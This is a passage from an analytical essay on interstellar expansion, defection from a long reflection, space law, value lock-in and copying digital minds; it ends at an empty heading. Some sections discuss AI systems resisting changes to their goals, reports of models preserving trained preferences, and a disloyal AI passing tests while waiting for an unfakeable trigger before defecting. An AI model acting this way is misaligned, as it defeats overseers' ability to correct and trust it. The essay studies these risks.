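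Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy that is still reachable. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens if intelligent life is common. For that purpose they only had to show that the project is possible under known physics, and they don't predict that anyone will carry it out this way.

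### Six hours of sunlight

The energy would come from the Sun, whose output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. To collect it, machines would take Mercury apart and turn about half its mass into a swarm of thin mirrors and other equipment orbiting the Sun. They could start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Power from the panels would lift material into orbit to be made into more collectors, which would power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable energy, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process. On these assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four.

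They assume a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and working arms, mainly because nature has produced lighter ones. An acorn can weigh as little as one gram and still grow into a large solar-powered structure. At the other extreme, Robert Freitas used very cautious assumptions in 1980 to design a replicator that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself.

Magnetic guns or lasers would launch the probes and stay behind, so a probe would need fuel only for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives its mass at launch:

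m₀ / m₁ = exp[ artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c) ]

Here m₀ is the launch mass, m₁ the mass that arrives, v the speed the probe has to lose, c the speed of light, and u the effective speed of the exhaust. For a fission rocket, Armstrong and Sandberg put u at about 4% of c. Stopping from half the speed of light takes a launch mass about a million times the payload, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne probe. They round this up to 35 tonnes and make similar estimates for other ways of slowing down. The last column of the table shows how long the Sun's entire output would be needed to power the launches, allowing for losses.

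| How the probe slows down | Launch mass | Speed (light = 1) | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5 | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8 | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| No main rocket, relying on cosmic expansion | 1 kg | 0.99 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

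Forty of the fastest probes would be sent to each target galaxy because dust would destroy most of those making the longest journeys. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade. A replicator that arrived safely would build a new swarm around a star and send probes to the galaxy's other stars almost simultaneously. Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

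Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design, and small errors in either have exponential effects. The number of probes needed for one to survive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies this is about 31, but with ten times as much dust it would be about 700 trillion. If a fission rocket's exhaust were a tenth slower, the launch mass would more than quadruple.

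The replicator itself is at least as speculative. An acorn depends on soil, water and air, and nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. With 500-tonne replicators, launching to every reachable galaxy would take between 750 and 11,400 years of the Sun's entire output. The puzzle that prompted the paper also gives some reason for doubt. By the paper's figures, civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at only half the speed of light, yet none seems to have done so. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, but some step in the plan may also be much harder than it looks.

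A defector would need far less than the full project. Accelerating one 5-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is less than two days of the world's present energy use. Making the antimatter to slow the probe down would be a bigger obstacle, since physicists have only ever produced minute traces. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that widespread space settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI starts driving explosive technological growth.

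### Catching a probe

Suppose one group sends probes to the nearby stars at 0.9 of light speed, and everybody else takes ten years to agree on a response and then sends pursuers at 0.99 of light speed. The probes are 9 light years away when the pursuers leave. The gap shrinks by 0.09 light years each year, so the pursuers catch up after another 100 years, 110 years after the original launch and 99 light years from Earth.

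The probes get to every nearer star first, and there are more than ten thousand of them. They reach the nearest, Proxima Centauri, in under five years, while people at home are still discussing what to do. If v₁ is the probes' speed, v₂ the pursuers' speed and T the head start, the distance at which the pursuers draw level is

d = T × v₁ × v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

The distance at which pursuers catch the original probes depends heavily on the difference in speed. Probes travelling at 98% of the speed of light would stay ahead for about 970 light years, and a pursuer that was no faster would never catch up. A shorter head start also helps. If pursuers launched within five months, they could reach Proxima Centauri before the original probes, so an enforcer would do much better to keep interceptors ready than to plan to build them after an alarm.

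A laser beam fired ten years after launch would take another 90 years to catch probes travelling at 90% of the speed of light. Each probe would also be a small target, and the gunners would know its position only from light that had left it years earlier, so it could dodge the beam by changing course slightly.

Arriving first does not guarantee that the probes would win, though. At a star 50 light years away, the pursuers would arrive about five years after them. On Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, a replicator needs decades to build a large industry and makes most of its progress at the end, so the pursuers would find a settlement that had barely started. But a 30-gram pursuer would arrive with no industry of its own, and nobody knows which side would win.

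The expansion of the universe gives a fugitive a better chance. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, and each eventually becomes unreachable from here. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could head for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that by the time anyone noticed which way it had gone, it would be too late to follow. They think this is more plausible for a civilisation already spread over several stars. A group could also scatter probes in every direction and count on some getting away. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) likewise expect groups in conflict either to flee at near light speed or to expand in large numbers and claim as many resources as possible.

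Armstrong and Sandberg think a dominant power could best prevent escapes by getting everywhere first. It would fill most of the universe with "police probes", which could stay unobtrusive and leave the galaxies otherwise unused. This would be an awkward remedy for people protecting a period of reflection, because they would have to begin with the launch they were trying to postpone. The alternative is to stop fugitives before they leave.

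### Holding a star system

MacAskill's worry depends on star systems being defence-dominant, meaning that whoever holds them at the start can keep them indefinitely. If later arrivals could easily drive out earlier ones, an early launch would settle little. But if star systems are defence-dominant, the way people first divide them has permanent effects. Under finders keepers, the groups with the most power at the time of settlement would keep that power. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. Even a principled division would do lasting harm if the principle was wrong, although the owners could trade or give away stars afterwards.

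Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, draws on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge to explain why the defender might have the advantage. He imagines a war between two civilisations that have each filled their own galaxy and invented everything useful. A laser fired from the Andromeda galaxy would strike the Milky Way without warning, but by the time it arrived, the information used to aim it would be 5 million years old. It could destroy planets and other targets on predictable orbits, but it would mostly miss habitats that moved at random. Fast projectiles could steer towards moving targets, but defenders might have up to 250,000 years to see them coming, and would only have to nudge them off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake in full view for thousands of years and then fight an enemy surrounded by its own factories.

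He concludes that each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first, so a land grab lasting a few million years would determine how almost all of the universe's resources are divided in the long run.

Much of this advantage comes from distance, so the argument is weaker for neighbouring stars. Between the Sun and Proxima Centauri, a laser's targeting information would be only about eight and a half years old. A projectile travelling at 90% of light speed would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch. A new settlement would also be small and concentrated in a few places, whereas the defenders who succeed in Wiblin's argument are mature civilisations that dispersed before being attacked. He warns that humanity is very vulnerable now because it lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

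Close to Earth, attackers may even have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, logistics and surveillance now favour them there. He is writing about US Space Force strategy, and we can learn little about wars between stars from satellites. But if he is right, an enforcer would find it easier to destroy a launch site near Earth than to dislodge a colony later.

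Even a launch that secured only a few stars could end the reflection. Everyone else would know that the new settlement might soon send out its own probes, and they might feel they had to claim the remaining stars first.

### Probes that wait for instructions

People could launch probes to claim distant territory before deciding what values to pursue there. MacAskill describes small spacecraft that would deliver an AGI and microscopic robots, build an industrial base, and then construct an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

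A radio signal sent long after a probe's launch could still reach a distant galaxy before the probe. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 0.99 of light speed would arrive some 25,000 years after a signal sent on the day of the launch. Humanity could launch the probe, reflect for 10,000 years and send its conclusions, which would still reach Andromeda before the probe. For Proxima Centauri, a signal would overtake such a probe only if people sent it within about two weeks of the launch. After any longer period of reflection, the probe would have to wait for the conclusions after landing.

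Whether such a launch counts as defection depends on whose instructions the probes will obey. If they obey only the group that sent them, the rest of humanity has lost the territory, even if the group is open-minded about how to use it. If they obey a decision that all of humanity has to approve, everyone else may lose nothing, and the probes could even protect unclaimed galaxies from a later defector.

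But the machines would have to keep their original goals for a very long time, throughout the journey and every round of copying, with nobody nearby to repair an error. Armstrong and Sandberg give some grounds for optimism. If probes travel directly to distant targets, only one or two settlement steps separate the original culture from its farthest colonies, which leaves fewer opportunities for drift. However, the same stability would preserve any mistakes in the design. Control of the transmitter would also become very valuable, because anyone who seized it or stole the codes could direct every waiting colony at once.

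### Seizing resources inside the solar system

Someone might take most of the solar system's resources long before anyone settles another star. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, estimates that a country or company that did so could gain about a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. It might then outgrow and dominate its rivals without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, include races to grab offworld resources among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress could bring.

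This route requires no interstellar travel. Its machines must mine and manufacture with little human help, but they could receive spare parts and instructions from Earth, so they are less speculative than a 30-gram replicator working alone. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could plausibly set up a small version of the mining operation on Mercury with technology not far from today's, though at great expense. Their 31-year timetable assumes full automation.

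An attempt to seize the solar system would also be easier to stop. Mercury is never more than about 12 light minutes from Earth, and nobody could dismantle a planet in secret. For most of the 31 years, the other powers could demand a share, threaten the owner's cities or attack the mirrors. Their chances would get worse as the swarm grew, so they would have to act while it still looked like an ordinary mining business. Enforcers of the reflection would have years to respond, but they might not agree in time that the mining had become a bid for dominance.

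Preventing the seizure would also delay the largest interstellar launches, because sending probes to billions of galaxies requires energy on this scale. It would not prevent a small launch.

### What waiting costs

Waiting wastes resources even if nobody defects, because stars burn their fuel and galaxies move out of reach. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, assuming that it contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer human lives. If computers powered by the stars ran human minds as software, a century's delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives.

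Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed, even though these numbers seem to imply that a long reflection would waste an enormous amount. The stars will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could provide, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. He calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

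Armstrong and Sandberg's later figures allow a rough estimate of the loss from cosmic expansion. Probes launched now at 0.99 of light speed could eventually reach galaxies that are currently about 13 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit closer by slightly less than a light year, which cuts the reachable volume by about one part in five billion, or roughly one bright galaxy out of four billion. Reflecting for 10,000 years would lose about two galaxies in every million, and reflecting for a million years would lose about one in 5,000. The fuel that stars burn in the meantime adds a loss of similar size, since a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years.

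For people who care about total value and don't mind waiting for it, cosmic expansion is therefore a weaker reason to launch early than the fear that somebody else will launch first.

### What space law forbids

The main legal barrier is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. A government that sent replicators to take over another star system would struggle to reconcile this with the treaty.

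The law is less clear on private actors. The treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it, but does not explicitly say whether a company may own what it extracts. The United States decided in 2015 that its citizens may own and sell resources they obtain from asteroids. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles launched by the United States and its partners in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. If mining an asteroid is lawful, it is hard to say how much more mining, up to the whole of Mercury, would be unlawful. MacAskill calls for public discussion of which private uses would violate the treaty before large amounts of money depend on the answer.

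The treaty would also be a weak restraint on a determined defector. It provides no police force, a government can leave it by giving a year's notice, and any penalties would fall on people who stayed on Earth. MacAskill observes that its wording reflects how its drafters saw space in the 1960s, because the Moon is repeatedly named first, with everything else as an afterthought.

He would like new laws or treaties to require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Another version would allow such travel only if inspectors could verify that its purpose was scientific. Restrictions could also be temporary, or take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. He thinks a clause on interstellar travel might meet little resistance today because most governments consider rapid expansion into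 space extremely unlikely in the next few decades, though this also gives them little interest in discussing it. In *Space governance*, Moorhouse (2022) also considers the field unusually tractable now, because international rules lag behind growing private interest in space.

Such a clause would have to ban replicators while permitting missions like NASA's Voyager probes. The Voyagers have already left the region dominated by the Sun's particle wind, although at their speed they would take over 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Someone could easily hide a 30-gram replicator inside a scientific spacecraft, and inspectors would have to find it before launch.

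## Can people or AI systems fix their own values permanently?

Inspectors can search a spacecraft, but a person or machine could fix its own values without doing anything that outsiders would notice. It might also have a good reason to do so. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score how desirable each outcome is. An agent would use its current goal to judge whether to change that goal. After a change it would work towards something else, which would probably serve the current goal less well, so it would decide against the change.

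Suppose a robot wants only to win chess games. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects it to resist any attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. If the change meant winning 5,000 games of each instead of 10,000 games of chess, the robot would count this as a loss of 5,000 chess wins, even though its altered self would be content.

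*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. Subgoals change all the time as an agent learns. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same final goals may matter more than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy.

The argument depends on how an agent evaluates its future, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed mathematically. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t, uₜ the agent's utility function at that time, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later times less weight. An agent could score a plan by its present goals:

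u₁(h₁) + γ × u₁(h₂) + γ² × u₁(h₃) + …

Or it could score each moment by whatever goals it would have by then:

u₁(h₁) + γ × u₂(h₂) + γ² × u₃(h₃) + …

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own score to the maximum. With the second formula, it would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess, while with the first it would leave the bug alone because using it wins no games. Everitt and his co-authors proved that an agent which uses the first formula and foresees the effects of rewriting itself will make essentially no changes to its goals, even if it can change them in any way at any time.

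### When an agent would let its goals change

The proof assumes that what an agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes others who can see its goals and react to them, as happens in several of the known exceptions. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise trade with it. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a machine that wants only paperclips meets a more intelligent one that can read its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. It obeys because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips than refusing.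 *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) analyses other strategic situations in which a machine would rewrite its goals.

So even an agent that no argument could persuade might give in to threats or payment. An enforcer could exploit this while a defector was still weak, unless the defector had also made refusing to give in one of its final goals.

Other agents have goals that include changing their minds. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and thinks this may be because they don't know exactly what their values are. They want their beliefs about what they value to improve as they learn more about themselves. Some people also choose to have a child expecting to love it in a way they can't yet imagine, perhaps because they already want to become the kind of person who would.

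If someone wants to do what is right but is unsure what that is, the argument for goal preservation supports further reflection. They have reason to protect both that wish and their ability to revise any particular opinion about what is right. *AGI and Lock-in* extends this to institutions, which might resist all change except from a few sources their founders endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection.

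Many agents may not have a tidy set of goals to protect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolution gave humans an immense variety of separate drives instead of a single utility function, and predicts that truly intelligent AI would need similar flexibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the parallel argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. An agent isn't necessarily likely to pursue survival just because survival would help it achieve some goal, especially if it has many goals to balance. The same objection weakens the argument that agents will try to preserve their goals. Someone who cares about twenty things, for example, may let one fade rather than spend time and money protecting it.

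Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, poses a further challenge. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) examines it along with the messiness of human motives. If understanding a moral truth were enough to motivate anyone, a sufficiently intelligent agent might abandon a bad goal. Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such truths.

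Researchers have observed some AI models acting to preserve preferences they acquired in training. This is evidence that a system may resist a change of values, but developers can still retrain these models, so we learn little about whether a system could resist permanently.

### The nobleman and the zealot

People have long tried to bind their future selves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist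 and see the man begging her as only his corrupted later self.

This arrangement stops the older man from acting on new opinions in only one decision, and it can't stop him from forming them. He can still argue with his wife, who may decide that she owes more loyalty to him than to his younger self. If he becomes a reactionary, he can still vote, write and spend the rest of his money accordingly.

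MacAskill's essay on path-dependence for Forethought describes "strong self-modification", which would prevent the change of mind itself. People can now alter their own beliefs and preferences only clumsily, for example by changing their friends, what they read or which drugs they take. A digital mind might edit the code or numerical weights that store its convictions. Biological people might eventually do something similar by altering their brains.

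One of his examples is a religious zealot who chooses to be unshakeably certain that his faith is true. Suppose a believer is instead 99.9% sure, and then sees evidence that would be 10,000 times more likely if the religion were false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, his confidence should fall to about 9%. If he had started at exactly 100%, it would stay there after this evidence, and after any other evidence that would be possible if his faith were true.

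The zealot could later have the edit reversed, so certainty alone would not make it permanent. But MacAskill describes self-protecting preferences, such as wanting to obey a particular religious teacher and wanting to keep that preference. Someone with both would refuse to undo the edit. Other people might still change his mind by force if they had access to his code or brain, so he would have to keep control of those too. Even then, his behavior could change a great deal if the teacher's opinions changed.

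People other than zealots might also make such edits. MacAskill suggests that a political extremist might choose permanent devotion to a party as proof of loyalty, and that communities might press their members to make themselves permanently abhor views the community considers unacceptable. An open-minded person who refused could then look suspect. He also thinks people's first choices about how to modify themselves could affect which values they end up with, even if they never deliberately fixed any.

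### Institutions that keep their founders' values

The AI-enforced constitution that MacAskill describes would not depend on judges and soldiers who might change their minds or die. In the fuller account by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, such an institution would first need a more detailed record of its values than any written constitution. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology, but the founders of a future institution could leave behind emulations of their own brains, or AI systems that had discussed a huge number of difficult cases with them, for later generations to consult.

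Digital error correction would keep the record intact. In its simplest form, a machine stores the same data several times and goes by the majority. If each copy of a digit has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

3p² × (1 − p) + p³

When p is 1%, this is about one in 3,400, and with five copies the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in 100,000. More efficient codes do even better. Similar methods work for computation. The duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much duplication as one of a million.

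These figures hold only if errors are independent. A meteor that hit the building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would also keep copies far away. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

But a perfect record doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. AI systems that act in the world have to keep learning, and if their values are mixed up with their other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning might change those values. The institution could limit this by regularly resetting its systems to an earlier state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and see whether they agreed. Long research projects need systems that accumulate experience, but the institution could require each new design to be approved by copies that had spent much less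 time on the subject.

A disloyal AI system might pass every test and wait, before acting disloyally, for a signal that its testers could not have faked, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and his co-authors would supervise a system whenever it received such an input, and would also examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote enough resources could make its AI systems highly transparent.

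All of this assumes that someone can give an AGI the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They reply that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of this task. The systems need not be more capable than humans, can be slow and expensive if a dominant institution has banned their competitors, and can have values slightly different from the founders'. If even this proves impossible, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, rather than human politics to continue as before.

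A more basic difficulty is telling drift from learning. Suppose a government founded in 1700 had kept copies of its founders' minds as judges. When a later generation wanted to abolish slavery, the judges might have concluded that something had corrupted that generation. Finnveden and his co-authors would count it as a sign of drift if the original mind read a fair summary of its successor's reasoning and was confident that the successor had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. This check is reliable only to the extent that the original mind is willing to learn from that reasoning.

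An institution that feared value drift enough could avoid disturbing arguments. It could use simple AI systems to recognise them, or stop philosophical and even technological progress. But if it stopped progress too early, it might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. And if honest inquiry would lead everyone to the same conclusions, only institutions that refused to inquire could keep different values forever.

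Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storing values and fending off opponents solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they have no argument that rules out every source of change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which a stagnant society could achieve, and they give at least a 20% chance that stability for a trillion years is feasible. A period of reflection lasting a few centuries is vulnerable to much weaker locks than these. Rival states might also use the same tools to make their treaties binding.

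### When self-binding harms everyone else

Self-binding harms others most when the people who bind themselves hold much of the power in an institution whose decisions need broad agreement.

Suppose an assembly of 300 delegates has to approve any plan for settling other stars, and a plan needs a two-thirds majority, or 200 votes. Ninety delegates, or 30%, have fixed their values in a way that makes them oppose a certain plan. Its supporters have to find their 200 votes among the other 210 delegates, so they need just over 95% of everyone who is still open to persuasion. If eleven of those delegates are unconvinced, the plan fails, although 199 people support it. In general, if a share f of the votes is permanently opposed and the rules require a share q, supporters need this share of the others:

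q / (1 − f)

| Delegates permanently opposed | Delegates open to persuasion | Share of these needed for 200 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 67% |
| 30 | 270 | 74% |
| 60 | 240 | 83% |
| 90 | 210 | 95% |
| 101 | 199 | Impossible |

Under a simple majority, the same ninety opponents would matter less, since supporters would need 151 of the other 210 votes, or 72%. The supermajority that Ord suggests for drastic decisions makes rash lock-in harder, but it also lets a fixed minority protect the existing arrangement, even after nearly everyone else has come to think it wrong. If the ninety permanently favoured a plan instead, to reach a supermajority they would still have to win over 110 of the others, a little more than half.

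The damage also depends on how long the bound delegates stay in office. If 2% of them died or retired each year and persuadable people took their places, the bloc would halve in about 34 years, and supporters would then need 78% of the remaining votes instead of 95%. Immortal delegates, or ones who could choose successors with the same convictions, would keep their veto for as long as the assembly lasted. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

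Longer lives might make less difference than this suggests if rulers usually lose power for reasons other than aging. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But it also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Immortality would matter most for rulers who had already protected themselves against coups and invasions.

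Finally, others may not need the bloc's agreement. If the 210 delegates could leave and settle their own territory, the ninety could veto only the decisions of the smaller assembly left behind. If the 210 couldn't leave, they would have to bargain. A bloc that no argument could move might still accept a trade, such as a guaranteed territory of its own in return for its votes, provided its fixed values allowed compromise.

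Being unable to give way can be an advantage in bargaining. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent in a conflict that adds a desire for revenge to its own goals and shows this to its opponent, who then has reason to believe the agent would retaliate even at great cost to itself. Omohundro credits the idea to Carl Shulman. A bloc in the assembly could similarly make itself unable to accept any settlement except the one it preferred, leaving the others to choose between that settlement and none. If two blocs of 101 delegates bound themselves to incompatible settlements, no settlement could ever pass.

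## Could one set of values win by copying digital minds?

Ninety delegates who wanted a permanent veto in the assembly of 300 would need eleven more. Persuading others takes time and may fail. But if seats followed population and the bloc consisted of digital minds, which run as software, the bloc could create the extra voters by copying its members.

A copied mind can start work at once with the original's memories, skills and convictions, whereas a human child takes many years to grow up and may then reject everything the parents believe. A group can also stop its copies' convictions from drifting by regularly replacing them with new copies of a saved original. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. The number of copies is therefore limited by how fast people can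 build hardware and pay for it. If one mind doubled every six months, after sixteen and a half years (33 doublings) there would be about 8.6 billion copies, more than the number of people now alive.

### How quickly a small group becomes a majority

Suppose two groups both grow exponentially, and one has a yearly growth rate higher than the other's by d. If the faster group starts with a share s₀ of the population, its share after t years is

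s(t) = s₀ × e^(dt) ÷ (1 − s₀ + s₀ × e^(dt))

A group that starts at 1% reaches 50% when e^(dt) equals 99, which takes about 4.6/d years. The table also shows the time for a group that starts at one in a million.

| Difference in growth rates (d) | From 1% to half | From one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 years | 690 years |
| 0.1 | 46 years | 138 years |
| 1.39 (doubling every six months while the others stand still) | 3.3 years | 10 years |
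| 8.3 (doubling every month while the others stand still) | 6.6 months | 20 months |

Starting ten thousand times smaller only triples the time, so an enforcer could not safely ignore a group because it was tiny.

The top row shows an advantage that a human group with large families might have, but human groups also lose members. If 1% of such a group left each year to join everyone else, its share would never pass half, because at that point the departures would cancel out the extra births. In general, if a fraction ℓ leaves each year, the share can't rise above 1 − ℓ/d. For faithful copies, ℓ is close to zero and the limit is close to 1, so the fidelity of copying matters as well as its speed.

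The formula assumes that d stays constant, which it would not do for long. If each mind needed one kilowatt (nobody knows the real figure), 8.6 billion of them would use about two and a half times as much electricity as the world now generates. The last doubling would require building more power stations in six months than exist today. Once growth slowed, a group's share would depend on how much of the hardware it controlled. Shares could then change without any growth because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an operator can delete one mind and immediately run a newer one on the same machine.

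Copying is hard to classify as defection because no single copy decides which values win. It may still be irreversible, because an operator could quickly delete a billion copies, but this would be mass murder if the copies were people. A group might therefore be able to make its gains permanent just by creating minds that it would be wrong to delete.

### Hanson's ems

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed picture of a society of copies. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of its connections on a computer before they can build human-level AI in other ways. He calls these emulations "ems" and applies standard economics to them, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation. As long as an em can earn more than its hardware costs, somebody can profit by making another, so the number of ems rises and wages fall. Hanson expects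 almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

All the copies of one human form a "clan", and Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, each clan might have billions or even trillions of members, and the economy would double at least every month, compared with about every fifteen years now.

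Influence would be extremely concentrated in copies of perhaps a thousand people, but no single clan of copies would win. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics in firms and cities. Copies of one person also diverge as they have different experiences, so members of a clan may come to disagree.

Hanson bases his growth estimate on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on past accelerations in growth. A critique on the economics site Econlib (2016) objects that he lacks the extraordinary evidence such an extraordinary claim needs. Even the slower growth rates in the table would matter during a reflection lasting centuries, so the problem of copying doesn't depend on monthly doubling.

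According to another critique, also at Econlib (2016), employers would probably mostly copy humble workaholics who were content to serve. If they did, convictions that favor obedience would spread fastest, and the people giving the orders would gain more influence than the people who had been copied. Competition might also keep modifying digital minds to suit their work until their goals changed, which is one of Assadi's routes to an evolutionary future. Unregulated copying could therefore end the reflection without any of the original parties getting what it wanted.

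### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups more unified than ordinary clans. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. This willingness makes them more productive because the group could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways and keep only those that learned best. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment.

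In a market where emulations earn just enough to rent the hardware they run on, even a modest productivity advantage is decisive. Suppose a superorganism arrives whose members produce 20% more than other emulations. It can offer up to 20% more for the same machines, and the other emulations can't keep running because they can't afford the higher rent.

Shulman's argument needs some people who would accept being deleted. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards saying that the person survives, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman says, the question is about a person's successor, and someone might feel differently about dying so that a sibling copy could use the computer. But a few willing people could be enough, since the process would multiply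 only those who were willing.

Superorganisms might also help protect a reflection. Shulman suggests that several of them could enforce a treaty by sending joint teams, made up of copies from each member, to inspect everyone's territory. The members would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that the inspectors could not carry military secrets home. He thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which would lower the risk from unrestrained competition but raise the risk of a permanent regime with bad values.

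### Votes, labour and military strength

Copying can bring a group votes, labour or military strength, and these gains have different limits.

A billion copies gain political power through voting only if the law lets them vote, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect digital people to have no legally protected rights by default. They warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. But denying them the vote may be a serious wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She lives under society's rules with no say in them, and the company that makes her doesn't let her form political opinions because it fears annoying its customers. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if minds like hers could vote and became a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to control transfer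 payments and the system of property rights. Their votes could then bring them every other kind of gain.

Chips, energy and ownership limit how much a set of values could gain from the labour of copied minds. A mind that earned $50,000 a year on hardware costing $10,000 a year could pay for four more. Once competition between copies for the same jobs pushed earnings down to $10,000, each mind could pay only for its own hardware, though a rich group might subsidise extra minds for other reasons. If a company owned both the machines and the copies' earnings, the profits would go to its shareholders, whatever the copies valued.

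Military strength depends on equipment as well as minds, because a copied soldier needs a vehicle or weapon to control. Shulman worries that superorganisms would take risks that others would not. He imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could restore its numbers in three or four doublings once it had new hardware.

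Uniformity is also a weakness. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that an attacker with one copy of a mind could experiment on it, find a psychological vulnerability and then use it against all the copies. Hackers might also replace a population of digital minds while leaving the hardware intact, and so take over the population's whole productive capacity. An army of identical soldiers could therefore change sides very quickly.

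### Rules for copied voters

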